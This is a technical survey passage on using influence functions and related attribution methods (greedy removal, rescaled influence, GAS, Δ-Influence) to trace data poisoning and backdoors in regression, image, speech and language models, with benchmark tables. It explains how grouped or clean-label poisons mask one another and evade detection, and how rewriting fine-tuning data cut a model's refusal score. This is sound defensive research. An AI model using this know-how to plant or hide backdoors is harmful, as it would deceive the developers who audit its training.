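A successful search is easy to confirm by dropping the set it found and rerunning the analysis, but a failed search is harder to interpret. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several search methods on linear regressions where dropping at most 1% of the data was known to reverse the sign of a slope. They counted a method as failing if the sign stayed the same after they removed the points it selected.

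In one test, 1,000 points followed a slope of about −1, and a single outlier at *x* = *y* = 1,000,000 pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1. Removing one point at a time and refitting the line identified the outlier, but the influence function selected an ordinary point. An outlier this extreme pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so it has hardly any error and gets a tiny score from the influence function.

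Scoring each point by the exact effect of removing it alone failed when the outliers came in a group. Huang and colleagues placed ten points around *x* = 25, far from the other 1,000, which changed the fitted slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Both additive methods selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points as the worst ten to drop, and the slope stayed positive after removal because of the remaining outliers.

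Both methods also failed on real data. In a gene-expression dataset of 65,539 cells, dropping 172 reversed the sign of a slope, but neither method could reverse it even when allowed to drop 656. In a set of 340 house sales, three houses with swimming pools determined the sign of the relationship between pool area and price, and both methods missed this.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the error can approach 100% of the joint effect. As two outliers with the same *x* and nearly the same *y* move ever further out along a line, the sum of their exact single effects goes to zero, while their joint effect approaches a fixed value that is generally not zero. In the line example with two poisons, moving them from *x* = *y* = 10 to *x* = *y* = 100 lowers the sum from 0.087 to 0.001, while the joint effect rises from 0.952 to nearly 1.

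### Removing one example at a time

The obvious remedy is to remove the top-ranked example, refit the model, rescore the remaining examples, and repeat. Removing one poison weakens the masking, so the next one gets a higher score. In the original line example, a poison's exact effect is 0.043 while its twin is present and 0.909 after the twin is removed.

This greedy search was the only approach that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, it took about 75 seconds, while summing exact single effects took 0.05 seconds. In 2024, Hu and colleagues compared greedy search with one-pass ranking on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network for handwritten digits. Greedy search found more influential sets in every case.

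But greedy search cannot undo an early mistake. In the thirteen-point example, it removes the unusual point first because 0.024 is larger than 0.021. With a budget of two, it then removes one poison and stops at a slope of 0.909, the same slope the one-pass ranking reached. Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that greedy search can fail this way when a cluster of similar points, such as a group of near-identical poisons, has the largest joint effect but some other point has the largest single effect.

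Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which greedy search with exact single effects failed, but Konrad and Kuschnig found failures in real trials. The results differ because Huang and colleagues asked whether a small set could reverse a conclusion, which any sufficiently influential set can show, while Konrad and Kuschnig looked for the most influential set of each size. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect but selected different points from the best set. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, one early choice left its effect well below the maximum for larger sets. Which points are selected matters more to someone looking for poisons than to an economist, because every wrong choice uses up one of a limited number of deletions.

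Computation is the larger obstacle for neural networks. Each step requires retraining, and because results vary with the random seed, Hu and colleagues averaged over five models even for their small network. At that rate, removing 250 poisons one by one would take 1,250 training runs. They used approximations to reduce the computation.

### An exact search for simple models

For the slope of a line, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast way to get the exact answer. Their identity gives the effect of removing a set of points as *W*/*G*, where *W* is the sum of *xr* over the removed points and *G* is the curvature that remains. The effect is greater than λ exactly when *W* − λ*G* is positive. For a fixed λ, this quantity is additive, so sorting the points by *xr* + λ*x*² finds the set that maximises it.

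The search starts with λ = 0, takes the top *k* points, computes their exact joint effect, uses the result as the new λ, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the thirteen-point example with *k* = 2, it goes like this:

1. With λ = 0, the unusual point scores 5.02 and each poison scores 2.37. The search selects the unusual point and one poison, whose joint effect is 0.067.
2. With λ = 0.067, the unusual point scores 5.09 and each poison scores 9.09. The search selects both poisons, whose joint effect is 0.431.
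3. With λ = 0.431, the same two points come out on top, and the search stops.

The term λ*x*² raises a point's score to account for the curvature lost when that point is removed. Ordinary influence scores ignore this loss, and including it moves the poisons to the top. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the procedure always ends at the best set of the chosen size. It took less than a fifth of a second to find a set of 100,000 among a million points.

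The method requires the effect to be a simple fraction, as it is for one coefficient in a least-squares regression. The analyst can include other variables after subtracting their effects. Neural networks have no such formula, so a defender could apply the search only to a simplified linear version of the model. Even an exact search finds only the most influential set, which may consist of poisons, duplicated records, or an unusual but genuine subgroup.

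### Rescaled influence functions

Another approach is to keep the additive scores but make each one more accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, start from the fact that the ordinary influence function ignores the curvature that leaves with an example. Their version recomputes the curvature without that example before estimating the effect of removing it. For linear and logistic regression, this amounts to multiplying the ordinary score by

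1/(1 − *h*),

where *h* is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1. In the line example, leverage is the share of the total curvature that the point supplies itself, *x*²/Σ*x*².

With a single poison, the leverage *h* is 100/110 and the factor is 11, which raises the score from 0.083 to the exact value of 0.909. With two poisons, each has a leverage of 0.476 and the factor is only 1.91. Each score rises from 0.023 to 0.043, which is again the exact effect of removing one poison, but the two scores still sum to only 0.087, so rescaling does not fix masking.

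It can improve the ranking, though, if leverage varies a lot, because high-leverage examples move up. Huang and colleagues' lone outlier is an extreme case. If all examples have similar leverage, the factor is nearly the same for all of them and the order hardly changes. This helps to explain why ordinary influence functions often rank examples well while underestimating their effects.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the ordinary and rescaled methods on logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds, removing groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and then retraining. The rescaled predictions were close to the real effects in almost every case, while the ordinary predictions were usually too small. On a task of telling cats from dogs, the ordinary predictions also ranked the groups in the wrong order. Some of the groups were clusters of similar examples, so a normal degree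 of similarity within a group isn't enough to make the rescaled method fail.

Their accuracy theorem shows what is. It compares the rescaled prediction with a Newton step, a more expensive estimate that recomputes the curvature without the whole group and that earlier work had found very accurate for logistic regression. For a group of *k* examples, the two differ by at most

*k*² η (1 + 2*C*)(ε + *CB*δ),

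provided that *k* is no larger than 1/(2δ*C*). Here *C* is the largest value of 1/(1 − *h*) for any example, *B* limits the size of any one example's gradient, and η limits how strongly the query depends on the directions that any one example constrains. The numbers δ and ε measure how far two different examples overlap, in the sense of constraining or pushing the same parameters. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which rules out neural networks trained in full.

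The bound is useful when the examples are mostly unrelated to each other. For random data with *n* examples and *d* parameters, where *n* is well above *d*, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the method is accurate for groups much smaller than *n*/√*d*. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 parameters, *n*/√*d* is roughly 200, ignoring constants.

Poisons that share a trigger and a label overlap by design. For identical copies, δ is their leverage. In the example with two poisons, the condition on *k* becomes *k* ≤ 0.55, so the theorem doesn't cover removing even one. If *c* identical poisons supply nearly all the curvature in their direction, the theorem covers removing about (*c* − 1)/2 of them, but never the whole group.

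Rubinstein and Hopkins also ran a small poisoning test on a logistic regression that told trucks from cars using features from a pretrained network. The simulated attacker added a randomly chosen test image to the training set with the wrong label, such as a car labelled "truck". The researchers then estimated how much removing this image would change the model's output on the same image, and checked the estimate by retraining. Over many such images, the rescaled estimates were close to the true effects, while the ordinary ones were too low.

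This case favours attribution because there is only one poison, it is identical to the query, and nothing masks it. The test also measured the accuracy of the estimated effect, not how often the poison ranked above the clean images. Rubinstein and Hopkins conclude that the method detects certain simple attacks better than ordinary influence functions do, but they "do not expect that RIFs are a secure general defense against data poisoning".

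### Adding interactions to the score

Correcting for masking itself requires a score that depends on which other examples are removed at the same time. One option is to extend the influence function to second order, which accounts for some of the curvature that the group removes. In the original line example, this raises the predicted effect of removing both poisons from 0.045 to only 0.089. Each further term is 95% of the one before it, so the series eventually reaches 0.952, but it takes 48 terms to get within 10% of that value. A few extra terms therefore work well when the interactions between examples are weak, but not when they are strong enough to mask a group of poisons.

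Heo and colleagues instead add a correction for every pair of examples in the group. The correction measures whether the two examples push the parameters in directions that have similar effects on the query. On logistic regressions, small neural networks and a nine-layer image network, the corrected scores ranked groups by their real effects much better than ordinary influence functions did.

This method still estimates the shift in the parameters to first order, and corrects only for how the query responds to that shift. If the query is the slope of the line, the response is linear, so the correction is zero and the predicted effect of removing the two poisons stays at 0.045.

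In classifiers, the correction also shrinks as the model fits the examples better. Heo and colleagues show that in logistic regression, the correction for a pair of examples is the product of the model's errors on the two and a measure of their similarity. If the model gives the labels of two poisons a probability of 99% each, both errors are 0.01 in size and their product is 0.0001. The pairs that a backdoored model has learned best therefore get almost no correction.

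## How accurate are influence estimates in deep networks?

Masking makes influence scores misleading for groups of poisoned examples even in a simple regression. In deep networks, the score of a single example can also be wrong, because the formula makes three assumptions that these networks violate.

The formula assumes a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum, so retraining without an example leads to one specific model. A deep network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting point. Retraining from scratch without an example can therefore produce a different model for reasons unrelated to the example.

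The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum, where the average gradient is zero. Developers often stop earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. More training would then change the model even if no examples were removed.

Finally, the Hessian must be invertible, because the formula divides an example's push in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the loss of a neural network is often flat in some directions and negatively curved in others. The formula divides by zero in the flat directions and predicts a shift the wrong way in the negatively curved ones.

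### Damping and approximate curvature

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing *H* with *H* + λ*I*. Setting λ = 0.001 hardly changes the predicted shift in a direction with a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.00001, the formula now divides by 0.00101, so the predicted shift is about 100 times smaller.

This could matter for backdoors. Low curvature in the direction of a trigger should raise the poisons' scores, and damping limits that advantage.

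Damping can't offset curvature below −λ, so researchers often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For common losses, the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative curvature, so damping makes it invertible.

The matrix is still far too large to store for a big model. K-FAC, a common approximation, represents each layer's curvature by two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have two million entries in total, instead of a trillion. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates how strongly the loss curves along each one. Both methods ignore interactions between layers, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better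 Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

These shortcuts reduce accuracy somewhat. In controlled experiments in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), influence scores predicted the outputs of retrained models better when the curvature approximation was closer to the true Hessian. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, and EK-FAC did better than K-FAC. However, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction in their language models.

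### The early evidence of fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in networks of increasing size. Their main measure of agreement was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. To save time, they removed an example and continued training the finished model instead of retraining from scratch.

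"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" starts with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because it can be modeled by a network small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a small difference, so most of the error had another cause.

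Basu and colleagues then moved to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 training images that scored highest for that test image. With weight decay, the Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
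|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Even for the small convolutional network, which has only 2,600 parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images in a separate test on a tenth of MNIST. Weight decay didn't always help. For the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without it.

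On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and retraining results for a ResNet-50, on both test images they tried. But retraining was a poor standard of comparison here, because training the original model a little longer, without removing anything, lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

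### Was the test at fault?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer, so their experiment was not an exact replication.

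They also criticised the use of Spearman correlation and retraining to judge influence estimates. Two of their experiments gave a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated and true effects matched closely in only one of them. During retraining on MNIST, the test loss jumped around, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum instead of adjusting slightly to the missing example.

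These objections cast more doubt on the explanation for the poor agreement than on the poor agreement itself. Epifano and colleagues also found that correlations fell sharply in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that such results don't show the scores are uninformative, because nobody knows how reliable the retraining used for comparison is.

### What influence functions estimate instead

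Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more precise explanation. In deep networks, they argue, influence functions are good estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters θ′ that minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*ᵢ(θ′, θ) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*; θ′) + (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

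where θ are the parameters of the finished model. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the finished model. *D*ᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on example *i* has moved. The second term rewards a higher loss on *z*, the example to be removed, and the third, which comes from damping, keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF thus describes how the finished model would change if it partly forgot *z* while otherwise behaving as before.

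Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from the finished model leads to different parameters than retraining from scratch.
- **Proximity gap:** damping penalises moving far from the finished model.
- **Non-convergence gap:** retraining an unfinished model also includes the effect of training for longer.
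- **Linearisation error:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the computer only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Only the last two are errors in estimating the PBRF, and for most networks they were at most a tenth the size of the other three. The pattern held for image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model, in which stopping before convergence contributed most. In logistic regression, where the formula's assumptions hold, all five were small.

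For several networks trained on MNIST, the team removed randomly chosen training images one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with three alternatives. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
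| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

A defender trying to explain a particular bad output may find the PBRF more useful than the leave-one-out effect, because it concerns the model that produced the output rather than a new one trained with different randomness. But it doesn't solve masking. Its first term discourages changes to the predictions on the other poisons, so forgetting one of 250 similar poisons may barely weaken the backdoor. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rises sharply with the number of examples removed.

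### Do the scores predict interventions in language models?

Results for language models are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks. They blame errors in the approximate curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

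A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids approximating the curvature. It computes the exact influence function by differentiating through the whole training run, with the starting parameters and data order fixed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), its scores predict the effects of removing training data almost perfectly, but each query takes about as much compute as training the model. This suggests that much of the inaccuracy in earlier estimates comes from the approximations and from randomness in training, rather than from the idea of influence itself. However, the training process must be smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. The predictions are also still additive, so a group of poisons can mask one another.

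Researchers have tested the less compute-intensive methods by deleting the examples they select. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used EK-FAC to find sentences that helped models with 67 million parameters learn 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside sentences that contained the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. For every pattern in all five models, accuracy on the pattern fell further than it did after removing similar random sentences, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. The effect was also specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences selected for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

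Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found much weaker effects from deletion. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and looked for examples that affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had large effects in the intended direction, and these were larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

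The contrast was similar for refusing harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, one of the models scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to teach the opposite behaviour lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten.

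Rewriting an example shows that it is a good place to teach the model something new, but not that its original response caused the behaviour. Deletion is the relevant test for a defender. The results may differ partly because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues started from models that might already have learned to decline questions. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning is closer to training from scratch if only the poisoned examples teach it.

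Sindlinger and colleagues instead checked whether the top-ranked examples contained the grammatical pattern or fact being tested. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact, and kept only test cases that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. They scored a sample of five million sentences by how much more each supported the correct answer than a wrong one. For the largest model, the best method's top ten contained the pattern in 86% of cases for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26% on two corpora.

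Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related to the query. For example, a sentence that mentioned Paris but not France could rank highly for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Such sentences may have helped the model, but a defender looking for poisoned examples would count them as false alarms. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives with 100% precision but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

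### What this means for finding poisons

A defender only needs poisons to rank above clean examples, and scores that are far too small can still produce that ranking, as in the example of the two poisons on a line. An error is harmful only if it lowers the scores of poisons relative to those of clean examples.

Agreement with retraining is therefore a poor guide to detection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are poisons and have the ten largest true effects. A method that lists the ten poisons first in random order, followed by the clean examples in random order, has a Spearman correlation with the true effects of only about 0.03, yet it finds every poison and has an AUPRC of 1. If another method orders the 990 clean examples perfectly but puts the poisons in the middle of the list, its correlation is 0.985. Its AUPRC is about 0.01, no better than chance, because 495 clean examples rank above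 the poisons.

The published correlations also measure something a defender may not care about. Basu and colleagues mostly checked the order among the 40 highest-scoring images. A defender who deletes all 40 doesn't need their order, but does need to know whether any poisoned images scored too low to be included.

Poisons should also be easier to detect than the single images in these tests. Removing one ordinary image from ImageNet has an effect too small to measure reliably, but a set of poisons has to change the model's output substantially for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents did this, while 250 typical clean documents would hardly affect the response to the trigger. The defender benefits from this large joint effect only if enough of it shows up in the poisons' individual scores, which masking can prevent.

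Accuracy may also depend on the query. In most of Basu and colleagues' comparisons, estimates were more accurate for the test image with the highest loss than for the one with median loss. A backdoored model is usually confident in the attacker's answer, so its loss on that answer is low, and the higher accuracy may not carry over to backdoor queries.

Bae and colleagues note that many researchers had already turned to a different test because the scores agreed so poorly with retraining. They deliberately corrupted some training examples and counted how many they could find using the scores. This test is also more direct for a defender.

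## Can attribution trace a known bad prediction to the poisons behind it?

Attribution is easiest when the defender already has a wrong prediction to use as the query. Even then, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that the standard methods of the time often failed to rank the poisons near the top. They traced much of the failure to one factor in the formulas and largely fixed the problem for small models.

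### An easy task that standard methods failed

Hammoudeh and Lowd began with a toy attack. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". They picked frogs and airplanes because networks trained on those photographs alone classified zeros almost at random. With the 150 zeros added, the networks classified every new zero as an airplane, so those classifications were due almost entirely to the planted images.

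They trained 30 networks from different random starting points. For each one, the query was a new zero paired with the label "airplane". The task was unrealistically easy, since the planted zeros were the only training images that looked anything like the query.

The test covered four methods. Influence functions and the representer point method use only the finished model. The representer point method compares the last-layer activations of the training example and the query, then multiplies the result by how badly the model fits the training example. The other two are versions of TracIn, which uses the model's states during training. The original version scores an example only at the training steps that used it, while TracInCP scores every example at every saved checkpoint.

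None of the four methods consistently placed the planted zeros in its top five, though TracInCP did best. Influence functions ranked photos of frogs highest, although frogs have the opposite label.

### The low-loss penalty

This happens because, by the chain rule, a training example's gradient is the product of how steeply the loss changes with the model's output and how that output changes with the parameters. For these two-class networks, as for logistic regression, the size of the first factor is one minus the probability the model gives the example's assigned label. As that probability rises from 60% to 99.99% for a planted zero, the first factor becomes 4,000 times smaller, falling from 0.4 to 0.0001.

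Networks learn the zeros quickly because the zeros resemble one another and nothing else in the data. Their median loss was generally several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and their gradients were smaller as a result. All four methods multiply by this gradient, so they rank well-fitted examples low. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

They also proved a theorem for models with a single output *a*. Suppose the loss ℓ(*a*) is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and is either symmetric around zero or always decreasing. Then

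ℓ(*a*) < ℓ(*a*′) implies |ℓ′(*a*)| < |ℓ′(*a*′)|.

A lower loss therefore always means a flatter slope. Squared error and the logistic loss both meet the conditions. Models with several classes mostly follow the same pattern. The theorem covers only the first factor of the gradient, but in the toy experiment the length of the whole gradient followed the loss closely.

The penalty is partly justified, because influence functions need this factor to estimate the effect of removing one example, as Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits showed. But removing one of the 150 zeros has little effect while the others remain, so a low score can be correct for a single zero but useless for finding the group.

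The penalty also helps explain why some methods did worse. Influence functions and the representer point method use the finished model, where the zeros' loss is very low. The original TracIn's scores depend on when training used each example. During the third pass through the data, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two nearly identical zeros could get very different scores. TracInCP avoids this by scoring all examples at the same checkpoints.

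### Dividing out the length of the gradient

The remedy is to compare only the directions of the gradients. Let θₜ be the parameters at checkpoint *t*, ηₜ the learning rate, and *b* the number of examples in each training batch. TracInCP gives example *z* the score

TracInCP(*z*, *q*) = Σₜ (ηₜ/*b*) ∇*L*(*z*; θₜ)ᵀ ∇*L*(*q*; θₜ).

The practical form of the original TracIn is the same sum, restricted to the steps whose batch contained *z*. Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced each gradient in TracInCP with a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and called the result gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

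GAS(*z*, *q*) = Σₜ (ηₜ/*b*) ∇*L*(*z*; θₜ)ᵀ ∇*L*(*q*; θₜ) / (‖∇*L*(*z*; θₜ)‖ ‖∇*L*(*q*; θₜ)‖).

To compute it, the defender does the following:

1. Save the parameters and learning rate at several points during training.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the query's gradient, using the label that the finished model gave it, and the gradient of every training example.
3. Divide each gradient by its length and take the dot product. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles.
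4. Weight each result by ηₜ/*b* and add up the results over the checkpoints.

A model with two parameters and one checkpoint is enough to show the difference. Suppose the query's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Clean example | (4, −2) | 4.47 | 4.00 | 0.18 |

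The dot product ranks the clean example far above the poison because the clean example's gradient is about 90 times longer. Cosine similarity reverses the order because the poison's gradient points in almost the same direction as the query's.

The query's gradient also needs rescaling. It tends to be largest early in training and at checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from the final one. Without rescaling, a few of these checkpoints could dominate the sum.

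A second version, GAS-L, rescales each layer of the network separately. In one pair of image backdoors, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient. A cosine computed over the whole gradient could therefore miss an attack that mainly affects the layers in between.

In the toy experiment, rescaling improved all four methods, raising AUPRC by a factor of up to 25. The five top-ranked examples were now consistently handwritten zeros, and GAS performed best overall.

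GAS is less vulnerable to masking than the older scores. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace* that, for fixed parameters, an example's gradient similarity doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the training data. Extra copies change the parameters and so shrink the gradients, but GAS removes the effect of that shrinkage.

This fix only partly works for the line fitted to thirteen points. The line has only one parameter, so every rescaled gradient is either +1 or −1, and the two poisons tie for first place with the unusual clean point. Ordinary influence scores rank the unusual point above the poisons. A neural network has many more parameters, so an unusual clean example's gradient is less likely to point in the same direction as the query's, but it still can.

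Hammoudeh and Lowd tested on clean data whether GAS finds examples that influenced the prediction or ones that merely resemble the query. They chose test images that models sometimes got wrong, deleted the highest-scoring training images, and retrained 20 models for each ranking. At every deletion size they tried, deleting the images chosen by the rescaled scores caused at least as many errors on the test image, on average, as deleting those chosen by the original scores. The rescaled scores may be poor estimates of the effect of removing one example, but they are better at finding groups of examples that jointly influence a prediction.

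### Four attacks on images, speech and text

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested the methods on four published attacks:

- **Speech backdoor:** a burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model mistake a spoken digit for the next one, such as 4 for 5. There were 21 to 28 poisons for each pair of digits and about 3,000 clean recordings.
- **Image backdoor:** one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern makes a two-class model mistake a car for a dog or a plane for a bird. There were 150 poisons among 10,000 images.
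- **Text poison:** 50 poisons among some 67,000 film-review examples make RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudge the sentiment of one particular review. The review contains no trigger. The attacker builds the poisons by swapping words, which produces phrases such as "a wonderful comesowdergo-age tale".
- **Image poison:** 50 correctly labelled images among 25,000 make the model misclassify one particular photograph, also without a trigger. The attacker alters the poisons slightly so that they surround the target in the network's internal representation.

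For each attack, the researchers picked a target at random and used the model's wrong answer as the query. The table shows the AUPRC averaged over their set-ups. A random ranking would have an AUPRC about equal to the share of poisons, which is listed in the first row.

| | Speech backdoor | Image backdoor | Text poison | Image poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisons | about 1% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
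| GAS | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GAS-L | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| TracInCP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| TracIn | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.70 | 0.09 | below 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Representer point | 0.09 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |

Methods that use only the finished model generally did worst, as expected from the low-loss penalty. Influence functions were an exception on speech, where they beat TracInCP. The penalty may not be the only reason for their poor results elsewhere, because the researchers estimated the inverse Hessian with a random sampling procedure and had to tune its settings to keep it from diverging.

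But the finished model contains most of the information needed to find the poisons. When Hammoudeh and Lowd computed GAS from the final checkpoint alone, it scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on four of the text targets. TracInCP, which used the whole training run, scored between 0.02 and 0.22 on the same four, so rescaling the gradients mattered more than following the training run. Using all the checkpoints still helped, particularly against the image poison, where it raised GAS's scores from between 0.60 and 0.84 to between 0.89 and 0.96.

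Some of the older scores got worse at finding poisons as more were added. As the number of text poisons rose from 10 to 50, the AUPRC of TracInCP fell from 0.58 to 0.32, even though the AUPRC of a random ranking would have risen. On speech, it fell from 0.77 with 10 backdoored recordings to 0.64 with 30. GAS stayed above 0.96 in both cases. The declines fit the idea that poisons make one another easier to learn and so lower one another's scores. But influence functions improved on speech as the number of poisons grew.

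A method can do well on average and still give a few poisons low scores. To test for this, the researchers put 1,000 weakened backdoor images into a training set of 10,000 and measured how well each method found the least influential tenth. GAS and GAS-L still found these well, while the AUPRC of the older methods generally dropped to nearly zero.

### Why the clean-label images were harder

On average, the image poison was the hardest attack for both GAS and GAS-L, though only narrowly for GAS. Some individual backdoors were harder. GAS scored only 0.74 on the one-pixel trigger that makes the model classify planes as birds.

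Backdoored images share a trigger with the query, which gives their gradients a common direction, but the clean-label images share no such pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that different poisons may match the target at different points in training, which would explain why combining checkpoints helps.

The attack's design may also spread influence unevenly among the poisons. The attacker looks for a weighted average of the poisons' representations that matches the target's representation. The weights need not be equal, so some poisons may contribute little and look much like ordinary training images.

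Deep k-NN, a defence designed for clean-label attacks, did much worse, with an average AUPRC of 0.09 when used to rank images. It flags images whose nearest neighbours in the network's representation have a different label.

### Later tests with a single bad image

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested newer attribution methods in the same situation, starting from one misclassified image. They planted 500 poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and flagged examples whose scores passed a cutoff. The attacks were a small patch, a nearly invisible pattern across the whole image, and Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack. The table gives precision first and recall second. Flagging at random would give a precision of 1%.

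| Method | Patch backdoor | Whole-image backdoor | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.9%, 93.6% | 1.4%, 70.6% | 1.0%, 49.8% |
| EK-FAC | 2.8%, 67.1% | 2.9%, 100% | 0.8%, 17.4% |
| Δ-Influence | 17.6%, 99.1% | 13.3%, 100% | 3.3%, 19.4% |

For the patch backdoor, EK-FAC flagged roughly 12,000 images, nearly a quarter of the training set, and still missed a third of the poisons. Its scores still penalize low-loss examples, which may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues didn't include GAS in the comparison, so their results don't show how well rescaled gradients would have done.

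Δ-Influence measures how EK-FAC scores change when the query changes. It gives the misclassified image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours the image, then repeats this with other changes. The poisons' scores drop almost every time, because the altered query no longer links the image to the attacker's label. A clean example's score may drop for some changes but seldom for nearly all, so the method flags examples whose scores fall past a threshold in almost every case.

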